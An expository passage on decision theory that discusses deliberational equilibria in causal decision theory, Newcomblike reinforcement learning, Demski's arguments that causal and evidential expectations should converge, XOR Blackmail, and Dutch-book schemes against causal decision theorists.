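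The path matters if the man has to act before his forecast settles. CDT recommends Damascus whenever p is above 0.45 and Aleppo whenever it is below. With k = 0.25, it recommends Damascus at every step in the table, but it would have recommended Aleppo at every step if he had started at 0.1. With either of the larger values of k, it recommends Aleppo if he is interrupted after three steps and Damascus if he is interrupted after four. CDT doesn't determine the starting forecast or the size of the steps.

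### Must the agent reach equilibrium before it acts?

Skyrms does not require an agent's beliefs to settle before it acts. The agent goes on recalculating for as long as its time and resources permit. Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, explains that it doesn't just take whichever action looks best after the first calculation because it would be incoherent to stop there while believing that further deliberation might change its decision. If the deadline comes before its beliefs settle, the agent has to rely on its present expected utilities. In a passage that Armendt quotes, Skyrms calls these the agent's best estimate of the utilities that will hold when it acts. He adds that, without special knowledge, an interrupted agent is no more likely to respond worse than better.

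But an agent that knows its own rule seems to have such knowledge. With k = 1, the man can foresee that his next calculation will favor the other option. His forecast is also hard to interpret. At p = 0.675, staying is worth 0.675 and fleeing only 0.225, so if he had to act at once, he would certainly stay. Yet he is 67.5% confident that he will flee. Harper suggests reading the probabilities as the best estimate of what the agent would do if forced to choose immediately. On that reading, the man would probably flee even though staying looks much better to him.

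Armendt takes the simpler view that the man should act on his current utilities. He argues that CDT applies at every moment of deliberation. On his view, whenever deliberation ends, for instance because the agent gets tired or is interrupted, the rational action is the one with the highest expected utility given the agent's beliefs at that moment. A different version of CDT would have the agent act on the beliefs it had before deliberating, but the agent could then choose an action while knowing that another is guaranteed to be better. Schwarz knows of nobody who has defended this version.

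Armendt's view must answer Andy Egan's objection that CDT sometimes recommends an action that the agent confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2008) adapts one of Egan's examples. Johnny can press a button that kills every psychopath. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% probability that he is a psychopath, so the expected value of pressing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. However, if he pressed the button, he would be 90% confident that he was a psychopath, and if he didn't, he would be certain that he wasn't. Once he decides to press it, the expected value of pressing falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.

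Armendt replies, about a similar example of Egan's, that the objection applies advice given at one time to a later decision. When Johnny thinks he is almost certainly not a psychopath, pressing is the better bet. After he becomes 90% confident that he is one, CDT recommends not pressing. Armendt suspects that the intuition against pressing comes from following the deliberation for exactly one step, since a further step would make pressing look good again. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, also replies to Egan, arguing that the objection fails if an agent's options are its intentions.

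James Joyce, in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012), sets a stricter standard. As Armendt describes it, an agent must use all the relevant information it can get without any downside. The man's leaning towards one city is relevant information about where Death will be, and each new calculation supplies more of it until he reaches equilibrium. He is in a position to choose only at that point, where his options are tied and he may simply pick one. Joyce holds that this was CDT's advice all along. The argument assumes that deliberating has no downside. Armendt expects Joyce to agree that an agent may stop early when the downside is large enough, but the requirement does not cover how the agent should then choose.

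Arntzenius goes further and holds that an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium, because he wants to rule out decisions that an agent can foresee regretting, as Johnny would regret either choice as soon as he had made it. He treats the step-by-step process as a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists. In Johnny's case, the two options are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which requires a credence of 10/99, or about 10%, that he will press the button. (Arntzenius prints slightly different values, but they do not make the options equally good under his stated utilities.) Because the ideal agent never goes through a learning period, Arntzenius has no advice for an agent that runs out of time.

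### Objections to waiting for equilibrium

Armendt's main complaint about the stricter accounts is practical. In a problem with many options and uneven payoffs, the equilibrium may be hard to calculate, and thinking always uses time that the agent could spend on something else. He suggests that an agent that recognises this kind of instability can "just pick" an option without working out the details, because it knows that its options will be tied at equilibrium. He thinks that Joyce and Arntzenius could accept this too.

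The shortcut works less well if the agent can foresee how it will pick. If the man decides to toss a fair coin, his credence in going to Aleppo becomes 0.5, so staying is worth 0.5 and fleeing 0.4, and the options are no longer tied. To keep them tied, he needs a device that chooses Aleppo 45% of the time, and he can't set it without finding the equilibrium first. A fair coin would be much worse for Johnny, because it would raise his credence that he is a psychopath to 0.45 and make pressing the button worth −39.5. Just picking is easiest to defend in the original story, where travel is free and a fair coin matches the equilibrium.

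As in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a chance device helps only if the predictor cannot foresee its outcome. Arntzenius avoids relying on a device by defining a mixed decision as a set of credences about what one will do. He admits this is odd, because decision theory then evaluates an agent's credences instead of its actions. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that this approach also miscalculates expected utility in many of the relevant cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's.

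Some problems also have several equilibria, and the starting forecast can determine which one the agent reaches. In Harper's example, the first player can take a sure 0.6 or choose left or right. The second player then tries to match that choice without seeing it. Left pays the first player 1 if the second player answers left and 0 otherwise. Right pays 0.8 against left and 0.2 against right. If both players start with even credences, left and right are each worth 0.5 to the first player, who gradually becomes certain of taking the sure 0.6. But Harper argues that a rational first player would never choose right, which pays only 0.2 against the best reply. The second player should therefore answer left, and the first player should choose left and get 1. Deliberation does not reach this outcome because nothing in the process corrects the even starting credences.

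When there are several equilibria, Arntzenius requires the agent to be in one with the highest utility. Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, also prefers this version of CDT to a permissive one that allows any equilibrium. He distinguishes an agent's initial credence from its credence after reflection, and thinks the best equilibrium should determine the reflective credence wherever the agent began. The initial credence is then irrelevant for an agent that can survey all the equilibria before it has to act. An agent that only follows its current utilities step by step may settle in a worse equilibrium and, by its own calculations, have no reason to leave.

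### The same instability across repeated rounds

A learner that has no forecast of its own choice can run into the same problem over many rounds. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car alternates at random between careful and aggressive driving, other drivers don't know its style that day, and careful driving may look better because it leads to fewer accidents. But if the car is always careful and everyone knows it, other drivers may cut in front of it more often. The result of driving carefully today therefore depends on how often the car drives carefully.

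Bell and colleagues model this as a Newcomblike decision process, in which the rewards and the next state may depend on both the agent's action and its policy, meaning the probability it gives each action in each state. They study value-based learners, which estimate the future reward from each action in each state and update those estimates from experience. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small probability ε of trying another. A softmax learner gives every action some probability but favours those with higher estimates, and lowering a temperature parameter strengthens this preference.

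Bell and colleagues' main theorem concerns a learner that increasingly takes the actions with the highest estimated values, and whose estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If such a learner converges to a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often, meaning that every action it takes there is among the best available, given that the learner follows the policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually find that another action has a higher value and move away from the policy. Several standard learning rules meet the accuracy condition if the rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, the learner explores forever and its learning rates are suitable.

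A ratifiable policy need not be the best one. In their version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor foresees only the policy, suppose the agent takes one box with probability x. One-boxing pays 10x on average and two-boxing pays 10x + 5, so two-boxing is always better by 5 for a given policy, and only two-boxing every time is ratifiable. But the average reward from the policy as a whole is

x · 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

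The average reward is 10 for an agent that always takes one box and 5 for one that always takes both. A learner that meets the theorem's conditions can therefore converge only to the policy with the lowest average reward.

A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies, because it may never discover that an untried action pays more. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy it converges to need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions it still takes pay the same. Always taking one box meets this condition, so a learner could settle on it by giving up on two-boxing early enough. Some problems still leave no good policy to settle on. In one of their examples, the first action pays 1 − 100(x − 1/2)² and the second always pays 1 less, where x is the probability of the first. The best policy has x = 0.505 and earns about 0.50 per round, but it is not weakly ratifiable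 because the two actions pay different amounts. Any learner of this kind that converges must end up always taking the same action, which earns −24 or −25 per round.

### Learners that never settle

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy. Arntzenius relies on a similar assumption for his equilibria. A predictor that reacted to whether a probability was exactly zero could violate this condition, but Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic, since a predictor that estimates the agent's probabilities by sampling will respond to them gradually.

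A learner may be unable to find a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus with free travel, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. An ε-greedy learner always puts most of its probability on one city, so it can't converge to this policy. It might still divide its rounds evenly between the cities over the long run, but its average reward approaches 0 as exploration dies out, because Death foresees the current policy in each round. If survival is worth 10, a learner that randomised evenly in every round would earn 5 on average, because it would survive half the time.

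Bell and colleagues prove two conditions on the long-run frequencies of such learners' actions in problems with a single state. If the frequencies converge and more than one action has a positive frequency, each of those actions must give the same reward as the others when the agent takes it every time. And when the agent takes any one of them every time, some other action must look at least as good, or the learner would have no reason to switch.

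A softmax learner can randomise evenly, but it may also fail to converge. Bell and colleagues construct the Repellor Problem, which has three actions and whose only ratifiable policy gives each a probability of one third. Near that policy, an action that the learner takes slightly more often also yields slightly more reward, so the learner moves further away. Bell and colleagues prove that a class of learners, including softmax learners with falling temperatures, almost surely never converges in this problem, provided the learners explore forever and update all actions at the same rate.

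Their experiments are more encouraging for a variant of Death in Damascus in which being caught in Aleppo pays 5, being caught in Damascus pays 0 and escaping pays 10. Here the ratifiable policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, is also the best one. They ran softmax learners for 5,000 rounds, with at least 20,000 runs for each rate of cooling, and the learners reliably converged to this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. A learner that cools too quickly may end up always going to Aleppo, which earns about 5 per round instead of 6.7.

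Bell and colleagues also tested a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the learner. They plot five runs each for softmax and ε-greedy learners. Neither kind settled in these runs, and the ε-greedy learners switched between actions in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that slow-cooling softmax learners do not converge in this game. Convergence wouldn't help the learner anyway, because the only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which loses 3 units per round on average, the lowest average of any policy. An agent that always played rock would draw every round and lose nothing.

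These failures arise because the learner compares actions while its policy, and therefore the environment's response, stays roughly fixed. Bell and colleagues mention the alternative of estimating how much each policy earns as a whole. In their version of Newcomb's problem, such a learner could compare the 10 it gets from always taking one box with the 5 it gets from always taking both. They think this avoids these failures in principle, but it is unclear how practical it is.

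## Do evidential and causal decision theory agree once an agent has learned?

The learners that Bell and colleagues studied estimate an action's value from its average result in the rounds when they took it. CDT's expectation for the same action can differ from that average, because CDT ignores what an action reveals about the hidden state. Abram Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, argues that experience should remove this difference for any action the agent keeps taking, so that CDT's expectation approaches EDT's. The argument does not cover actions the agent has given up, so the two theories may still recommend different choices forever.

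### Expectations that experience keeps correcting

Demski starts from a requirement on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if something were the case. Supposing something true should lead only to truths. For example, supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should give us ordinary arithmetic, even though supposing that 2 + 2 = 3 may give us a strange one. Likewise, when an agent that fully understands its problem asks what would happen if it took the action it is about to take, the answer should be what will actually happen.

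A learner does not yet understand its problem, so Demski asks for a weaker condition, that nobody should be able to systematically correct its counterfactual expectations. He admits this is vague. He intends it to work like the logical induction criterion, which allows finite errors but rules out errors that an efficient trader could profit from forever. If similar situations recur, the agent's expectation for the action it takes should not keep differing from the result.

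Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with the 90% predictor in every round. The agent takes one box in half of the rounds and cannot tell beforehand which half. The million is then in the opaque box half the time.

| | cdt | edt | Average result when taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $500,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Two boxes | $501,000 | $101,000 | $101,000 |

CDT's expectation is $400,000 too low whenever the agent takes one box and $400,000 too high whenever it takes both. Anyone who noticed this could correct the errors with a simple rule. After the correction, the two columns of expectations match, and the agent should take one box.

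A causal decision theorist can object that the rounds in which the agent takes one box are not a fair sample. The million is more common in those rounds because the predictor foresaw the choice. Similarly, a doctor who gives a drug mostly to healthier patients will overestimate its effect by averaging their results. To measure the effect of taking one box, the agent would have to choose independently of the prediction.

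Demski's earlier argument that CDT and EDT agree assumed what he calls implementability, which means that when an agent randomises, nothing influences its action except its decision to randomise in that way. The action then carries no further information about the hidden state, so the two theories' formulas coincide. The assumption fails if a predictor can foresee how the agent's coin will land. Demski considers implementability the hardest part of his argument to accept, and he says none of the arguments he gives in its place is watertight.

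### Rigged matching pennies

His main example is an unfair game of matching pennies. The agent picks heads or tails, and its opponent sees the pick before replying, so the agent always loses and gets 0. If the agent evaluates each option while holding the opponent's reply fixed, it finds in every round that it would have gotten 1 by picking the other option.

Let p be the probability the agent gives to picking heads. If it is going to pick heads, the reply will be one against which heads pays 0 and tails pays 1. If it is going to pick tails, the payoffs are reversed. Before it knows its pick, therefore,

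cdt(heads) = 1 − p

cdt(tails) = p

The agent prefers whichever side it least expects itself to pick. It becomes unable to predict its own picks, p settles near 1/2, and it expects 1/2 from either side. After 1,000 rounds it has expected about 500 in total and received nothing.

The evidential expectation is 0 for both sides, since that is what each side pays when the agent picks it. The CDT agent can work this out too, but its decision rule doesn't use the information. This doesn't reduce its earnings as long as heads and tails are the only options. But if the agent may also decline to play for a sure 1/4, EDT recommends declining, because 1/4 is more than 0. A CDT agent that expects to play always values at least one side at 1/2 or more, so it turns down the 1/4. Over 1,000 rounds, the EDT agent earns 250 and the CDT agent earns 0.

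(Demski's post says at this point that the EDT agent keeps pursuing the 1/2. This must be a slip for "CDT agent", since the same paragraph says that an EDT agent expects 0 from each side.)

Most causal decision theorists would reject the agent's expectations in this version of the game. The agent's pick causes the opponent's reply, so a correct causal diagram has an arrow from the pick to the reply, and both sides are then worth 0. Demski also attributes the error to the counterfactuals. But if the opponent predicts the pick instead of seeing it, the game becomes Death in Damascus with free travel and an infallible Death, and orthodox CDT does give the expectations above. In either version, the no-overestimation condition for boundedly rational inductive agents rules out the error, because such an agent cannot keep estimating 1/2 for choices that yield 0.

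### Agents that would not replace themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own program may prefer to become a different kind of agent. The CDT agent in the rigged game has a reason to do so, because it knows before each round that whatever it picks will pay 0. It would therefore hand control to a program that declines to play. Theorists say an agent "tiles" if it is content to be succeeded by agents that reason as it does.

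Demski connects the correctability principle to a tiling theorem by Sam Eisenstat about agents that use logical induction. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent does not envy another agent's sequence of actions. One condition is that, in the limit, the value the agent assigns to its best action equals the value it expects from acting. The agent in the rigged game fails this condition because it assigns 1/2 to its best action but expects to get 0.

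An agent can meet the condition by learning to predict its own choices, but some problems make that impossible. Suppose someone pays the agent $100 minus $1 for each percentage point of probability it gave to the action it takes. If it is certain it will go left, left pays nothing and right pays $100, so it would do better to go right. The agent also meets the condition if its counterfactual and evidential expectations are equal for every action it might take, so agreement between CDT and EDT is sufficient for this part of the theorem. Demski does not claim that agreement is necessary, because the differences for separate actions could happen to cancel out, although he finds that odd.

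The theorem also proves less than its name suggests. An agent that envies nobody's actions may still want to rewrite itself, for example to commit to a whole policy in advance. Alex Appel has a preliminary result that does cover self-modification, and Demski says it starts from a very similar assumption.

### How self-knowledge changes EDT's advice

So far, CDT's recommendations have had to move towards EDT's. When an agent learns about itself, EDT's can instead move towards CDT's. Suppose that half of all people lean towards taking one box and half towards taking both, and that people follow their leaning 90% of the time. The predictor detects the leaning perfectly but knows nothing else about the choice. It puts the million in the box for those who lean towards one box, so it is right 90% of the time.

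An agent that doesn't know which way it leans should expect $900,000 from taking one box and $101,000 from taking both, as before. But it gradually learns its leaning from its past choices. The table shows what EDT recommends as the agent becomes more confident that it leans towards one box.

| Confidence in leaning | Chance of the million, given one box | Chance of the million, given two boxes | EDT's recommendation |
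|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | One box, by $799,000 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 50% | One box, by about $487,000 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 91.7% | One box, by about $81,000 |
| 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.1% | One box, by about $7,800 |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 99.91% | Two boxes, by about $110 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Two boxes, by $1,000 |

Once the agent is certain of its leaning, it learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice. The same holds for any predictor that knows no more about the choice than the agent does. Both options then have the same chance q of yielding the million, so EDT's calculation matches CDT's, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000. A predictor that can foresee the choice itself still knows something the agent doesn't, so the correlation remains and EDT still recommends one box. EDT's advice therefore depends on how much the agent can already foresee about its own choice,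 as well as on the predictor's accuracy. Similarly, if the cat parasite from earlier makes people pet kittens only by making them fond of cats, an agent that knows how fond of cats it is learns nothing from petting a kitten about whether it is infected.

Since the change depends on self-knowledge, it can come late. In the table, EDT still recommends one box at 99.9% confidence. The calculation also assumes that people keep following their leanings 90% of the time, which would no longer hold for an agent that always took EDT's final advice.

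Everitt and colleagues describe a related case in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once an EDT agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. Agents that take both boxes do far worse on average than agents that take one, so an EDT agent avoids looking, even if looking is free. A CDT agent is indifferent to looking because it will take both boxes anyway.

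### A conjecture about learnable environments

Demski suspects that in some class of decision problems, rational CDT agents come to choose as EDT recommends. A more specific conjecture, also unproved, is that all counterfactual expectations converge to the evidential ones if the environment is learnable and free of traps and the agent is farsighted. The reasoning is that a lasting gap between the two expectations gives the agent a reason to test the action, and if it does so often enough, the correctability principle applies.

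For example, suppose an agent's usual action yields 0.5 per round. Another action has a counterfactual expectation of 0.3 and an evidential expectation of 0.8, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the evidential figure is correct. If trying the other action once would show which figure is correct, the expected loss from the test is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The expected gain is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for the test round and for each later round. An agent that cares about more than five later rounds should run the test, and one that cares only about the present round should not.

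The two expectations may therefore never converge if the agent is shortsighted. The same is true if it suspects a trap, since it could then lose far more than 0.18 by testing. In these cases, the evidential expectation is not well informed either, so the agent has little reason to prefer it. Tests can also mislead if a predictor can tell an experiment from an ordinary choice, because the result may then be poor evidence of what the action would yield when the agent takes it routinely.

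### XOR Blackmail

The correctability principle compares expectations with results, so it does not apply to actions the agent never takes. Demski calls this a major caveat and illustrates it with XOR Blackmail.

In the standard version of this problem, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 if asked to in a letter that explains the whole setup. It sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. ("XOR" means "one or the other, but not both".) Should a homeowner who receives the letter pay?

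Given the letter, paying is proof that there are no termites and refusing is proof that there are:

edt(pay) = −$1,000

edt(refuse) = −$1,000,000

EDT recommends paying. But paying does not remove termites. If t is the probability of termites once the letter has arrived, then

cdt(pay) = −t × $1,000,000 − $1,000

cdt(refuse) = −t × $1,000,000

CDT recommends refusing, whatever the value of t.

Suppose this happens year after year. A homeowner who always refuses gets the letter only in years with termites, learns that t = 1, and correctly expects to lose $1,000,000. One who always pays gets it only in years without termites and correctly expects to lose $1,000. (In this version, only the one who pays expects no disaster, though Demski writes that both do.) The two theories agree about the results of the choice each homeowner makes and disagree only about the choice that homeowner never makes,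 so neither homeowner ever sees evidence of an error.

The evidential homeowner does worse overall. If termites appear in 1% of years, always refusing costs $10,000 a year on average, all of it from termites. Always paying costs $10,990, because the homeowner also pays $1,000 in the 99% of years without termites.

Having the agent occasionally take the other action does not necessarily settle the disagreement. Suppose a CDT homeowner pays at random 1% of the time, and the predictor foresees when. Half of the letters then arrive in years with termites, so t = 1/2 and cdt(pay) = −$501,000. But each time the homeowner pays, the loss is only $1,000. An observer could systematically correct this error in the homeowner's expectations, but the correction would make the homeowner's choices worse, because the homeowner would start paying, which is the more expensive policy.

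Demski considers defining CDT as the limit of agents that take every action with some small probability. CDT would then agree with EDT here, but he gives no reason to require this definition. He is inclined not to count XOR Blackmail as a counterexample. The predictor has to work out how the homeowner would respond to a letter even in years when it sends none, so the homeowner's losses depend on a policy as well as on an act. He thinks such problems call for updateless choice.

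### Agents that learn to predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose hypotheses, called universes, each describe the agent and its environment together. The agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its observations, and it chooses actions by the evidential formula. If its prior gives positive probability to the true universe, its predictions of both its observations and its own actions almost surely converge to the correct probabilities.

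That condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, and the agent's behaviour depends on its prior. Meulemans and colleagues construct priors that meet the condition, but only for idealised agents that can consult an uncomputable oracle.

Self-prediction does not lead these agents to agree with CDT. In one example, two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior.

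Let c be the agent's current probability that the other is a copy, and let x be the probability that an independently drawn policy would cooperate in this round. Then

edt(cooperate) = 2 × (c + (1 − c)x)

edt(defect) = 1 + 2 × (1 − c)x

The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent should cooperate once c exceeds 1/2. Because the agents are identical, they always act alike, and each round of matching actions raises c. After k rounds of mutual defection,

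c = α / (α + (1 − α)m)

where m is the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in all k rounds. Suppose α = 0.1. Suppose also that 5% of the prior is on policies that would never stop defecting, and that the rest is on policies that first cooperate in round 1, 2, 3 and so on, with each round getting half the weight of the one before. Then c rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.504. The agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth onwards. If α were below about 0.048, they would defect forever.

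CDT recommends defecting in every round, since defecting earns 1 more whatever the other agent does. The two theories therefore agree for the first four rounds and disagree once the agents have learned enough about each other. A CDT agent that always defects against its copy correctly expects to get 1, so it has no reason to change under the correctability principle.

A causal learner can also end up cooperating if it has a suitable false hypothesis about its environment. Meulemans and colleagues give such a learner a prior probability α that its environment copies its action. The same calculation applies, and with a large enough α the learner cooperates because it believes that its cooperation causes the other agent's. That belief is false, since the two agents choose simultaneously, but no observation contradicts it. The learner's counterfactual expectations match the evidential ones because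 it has learned the wrong causal model.

In the limit, each agent becomes certain that both will cooperate, so the probability of the other's response to its own defection is no longer defined. Meulemans and colleagues define it by taking a limit of models in which every action has positive probability. If the models give probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, with ε shrinking to zero, defecting is worth 1 and the agent should cooperate. If they instead give the ε to the agent defecting alone, defecting is worth 3 and the agent should defect. Both sequences of models approach the same certainty of mutual cooperation, so the agent's experience does not determine which one it should use.

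The problem is worse in environments where the agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs that make each agent's policy its best choice and that are never contradicted by what the agent observes. For example, each agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be catastrophic, so it never departs and never finds out that the belief is false.

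## Can a bookmaker profit while the two theories disagree?

When CDT and EDT give different expected values for the same action, an agent may price a bet about that action differently before it starts choosing than while it is choosing. A bookmaker can try to sell the agent the bet at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. Demski designed a scheme of this kind against CDT agents and later replaced it with a more careful version.

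### A bet on the agent's own action

Let a be an action for which cdt(a) and edt(a) differ, and let U be the utility the agent gets from its original decision. Just before the agent chooses, the bookmaker offers it a bet at a price of 2d. The bet is void unless the agent takes a, in which case it pays

(cdt(a) − U) · s

where s is 1 if cdt(a) is greater than edt(a) and −1 if it is smaller. In effect, the buyer bets on EDT's expectation and against CDT's.

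Suppose P(a) = 0.05, cdt(a) = 10 and edt(a) = 4, so the bet pays 10 − U. Demski assumes that before the choice, the agent prices this bet by its ordinary conditional probabilities, as it would price a bet on the weather. Given that it takes a, it expects U to be 4 and the payout to be 6. The chance that it takes a is 5%, so the bet looks worth 0.3, and the agent is willing to pay 0.2 for it.

The bookmaker then offers to buy the bet back for 0.1 as part of the choice, so each action can be taken with or without the sale. A CDT agent now evaluates its options by intervention. When it considers a, it expects U to be 10, so the bet pays nothing on average. When it considers any other action, the bet is void. It therefore sells the bet regardless of which action it takes, and loses 0.1 for certain.

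The agent buys only if the price is below what the bet seems to be worth, so the loss d satisfies

d < ½ · P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|

The bookmaker needs to know P(a), cdt(a) and edt(a), which the agent also knows, but doesn't need to predict the agent's choice. This matters because a sure profit from inside information would not count as a Dutch book. Demski concludes only that the two expectations should agree for any action the agent might take. He doesn't treat the result as a reason to prefer EDT.

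The scheme as described seems to work only on an agent that doesn't look ahead, since one that did would not pay 0.2 for a bet it will soon sell for 0.1. Demski's earlier version made the later offer whether or not the agent had accepted the first one, and the same change works here. During the choice, the bookmaker offers the agent 0.1 to take the seller's side of the bet, even if the agent doesn't own one. The agent foresees that it will accept, because the bet will look worthless to it by then. If it has bought nothing, it expects to receive 0.1 and owe 0.3 on average, for a loss of 0.2. If it first buys the bet for 0.2, the two positions cancel and it loses exactly 0.1, so it should buy even if it foresees the whole scheme.

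### Objections to the scheme

The scheme requires the agent to give a positive probability to an action whose two expectations differ. An agent that knows it follows CDT can often work out what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, it is certain that it will take both boxes, so a bet on what happens if it takes only one is worth nothing to it, and the two theories agree about the result of taking both.

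Alex Mennen doubts that any realistic source of uncertainty would make the argument work. One possible source is forced exploration, which gives every action some small probability. The agent would then buy a bet on an action it rarely takes. But if it sells the bet as part of its preferred choice, it gives up nothing, because the bet is void whenever it carries out that choice. The bet pays only in the exploratory rounds, and if the agent can decide separately whether to sell in those rounds, it will keep the bet and collect.

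The agent might instead be uncertain because it expects to learn something before it chooses. Its expectations may then change, so the contract has to specify which expectations it means. If it means the earlier ones, the contract may still be worth something to the agent later. If it means the later ones, the agent won't buy the contract, because it knows that it will never take an action that looks worse at the time.

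Demski replies that CDT is supposed to advise every agent, including one that explores. The exploring agent may not lose money, but he says CDT would still advise it to accept a Dutch book. He adds that defenders of CDT already rely on cases that an agent following either theory could hardly face, such as those in which a hidden medical condition drives people's choices. This reply changes the objection, which is now to the advice CDT gives an agent that doesn't follow CDT. Demski also points out that an agent with limited computation usually can't be certain what its own calculation will recommend until it finishes calculating.

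Demski grants that if the agent does know its act, the argument shows only that the two expectations agree for that act. A causal decision theorist can accept this in Newcomb's problem, but less easily in Death in Damascus. With free travel and an infallible Death, the man's forecast settles at 1/2 for each city. Going to Aleppo then has a counterfactual expectation of 1/2 and an evidential expectation of 0. The bet on Aleppo looks worth 1/4 beforehand, so he could buy it for 0.2 and sell it for 0.1. His uncertainty comes from deliberating as CDT requires, so Mennen's point about exploration does not apply.

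The bet may also change the agent's choice. A commenter called Diffractor raised this objection to Demski's earlier version, using the example of an agent that can go left for 0 or right for −10. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes the agent, makes it go right and lowers its payoff by a further 1,000. Since the agent hardly ever goes right otherwise, edt(right) is about −1,010 while cdt(right) is about −10. A bet that pays 12 for going right unharmed would make right the better choice, and going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray. The revised bet avoids this problem because the agent values it at zero while choosing. If the chance of a ray strike is one in a million, the bet is worth about 0.001 beforehand, and the agent loses less than 0.0005.

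Demski also suggests scaling bets down until they are too small to outweigh the other differences between the actions. He still has to assume that buying the bet leaves the agent's other probabilities unchanged. Dutch book arguments generally make this assumption, but he concedes that it is not fully convincing when the bets are about the agent's own actions.

Demski argues that the agent isn't entitled to change its mind just because it supposes, when considering an action, that it will take it. Supposing something is different from learning it, and the agent observes nothing between the two offers. Even if it did learn something, it would sell the bet whatever it learned. Someone who knows today that she will want to sell a ticket at half price tomorrow, whatever the news, shouldn't buy it.

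### How the losses add up

Demski accepts that an agent with limited computation may lose some money to bookmakers, much as the logical induction criterion allows any finite loss. He suggests that such an agent could have larger and longer-lasting disagreements about actions it is less likely to take. Whether the total loss stays finite depends on how quickly the disagreement and the probability of the action shrink.

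Suppose the bookmaker repeats the scheme in every round t. The table adds up the limit ½ · P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)| for several rates. The rates are invented to illustrate the argument and do not come from a theorem about how learners behave.

| P(a) in round t | Disagreement in round t | Limit after 1,000 rounds | Limit after 1,000,000 rounds | Limit over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/√t | 3.1 | 99.9 | None |
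| 0.1 | 1/t | 0.37 | 0.72 | None |
| 0.1 | 1/t² | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 1/t | 1 | 3.7 | 7.2 | None |
| 1/t² | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The disagreement goes to zero in the first three rows, but the total stays finite only in the third, so convergence alone does not bound the loss. With a disagreement of 1/t, the limit on the loss grows without bound, but so slowly that it takes about 270 million rounds to reach 1. The first row is more worrying in practice because the error of an average typically shrinks like 1/√t. An agent that learned its expectations by averaging results could lose a substantial amount while those expectations converge.

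The bookmaker can come as close to these limits as it likes, and can exceed them. The factor of ½ comes from Demski's choice to have the bookmaker buy the bet back at half price. The agent thinks the bet is worthless and would sell it for almost nothing. Buying at that price would nearly double every figure in the table without changing which totals are finite.

In the last two rows, the disagreement never shrinks, but the agent becomes less likely to take the action over time. If the probability of taking it falls as 1/t², the total loss stays below 0.83. But the agent then takes the action fewer than two times in total on average, so it has little chance to discover its error. If the probability falls as 1/t and the rounds are independent, the agent almost surely takes the action infinitely often. It then keeps receiving evidence that would correct its expectation, and if it ignores that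 evidence, its losses can grow without limit.

In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, Demski asked what assumptions a general theorem would need. One reader suggested a game in which each of a large group of CDT agents answers "Sensible" or "Exceptional". Answering "Sensible" earns $1, and then everyone in the majority loses $2 and everyone in the minority gains $2. Each agent tries to guess the majority's answer and avoid it, but agents that reason alike give the same answer. If they all say "Sensible", each loses $1. The house profits if more than two-thirds say "Sensible". After enough rounds, the agents' guesses may spread out and the profit may disappear, but the reader expects the house to have made a lot of money by then.

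### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer found a simpler way to take money from a CDT agent. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomise in a way that is unpredictable to her.

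Whichever box the buyer takes contains money with probability 0.25. Buying is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and EDT recommends declining. But CDT takes the contents as fixed. The seller left at most one box empty, so the buyer must assign at least one box a probability of 1/2 or more of being full. Buying that box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying it, even though the buyer will regret the purchase as soon as he has made it.

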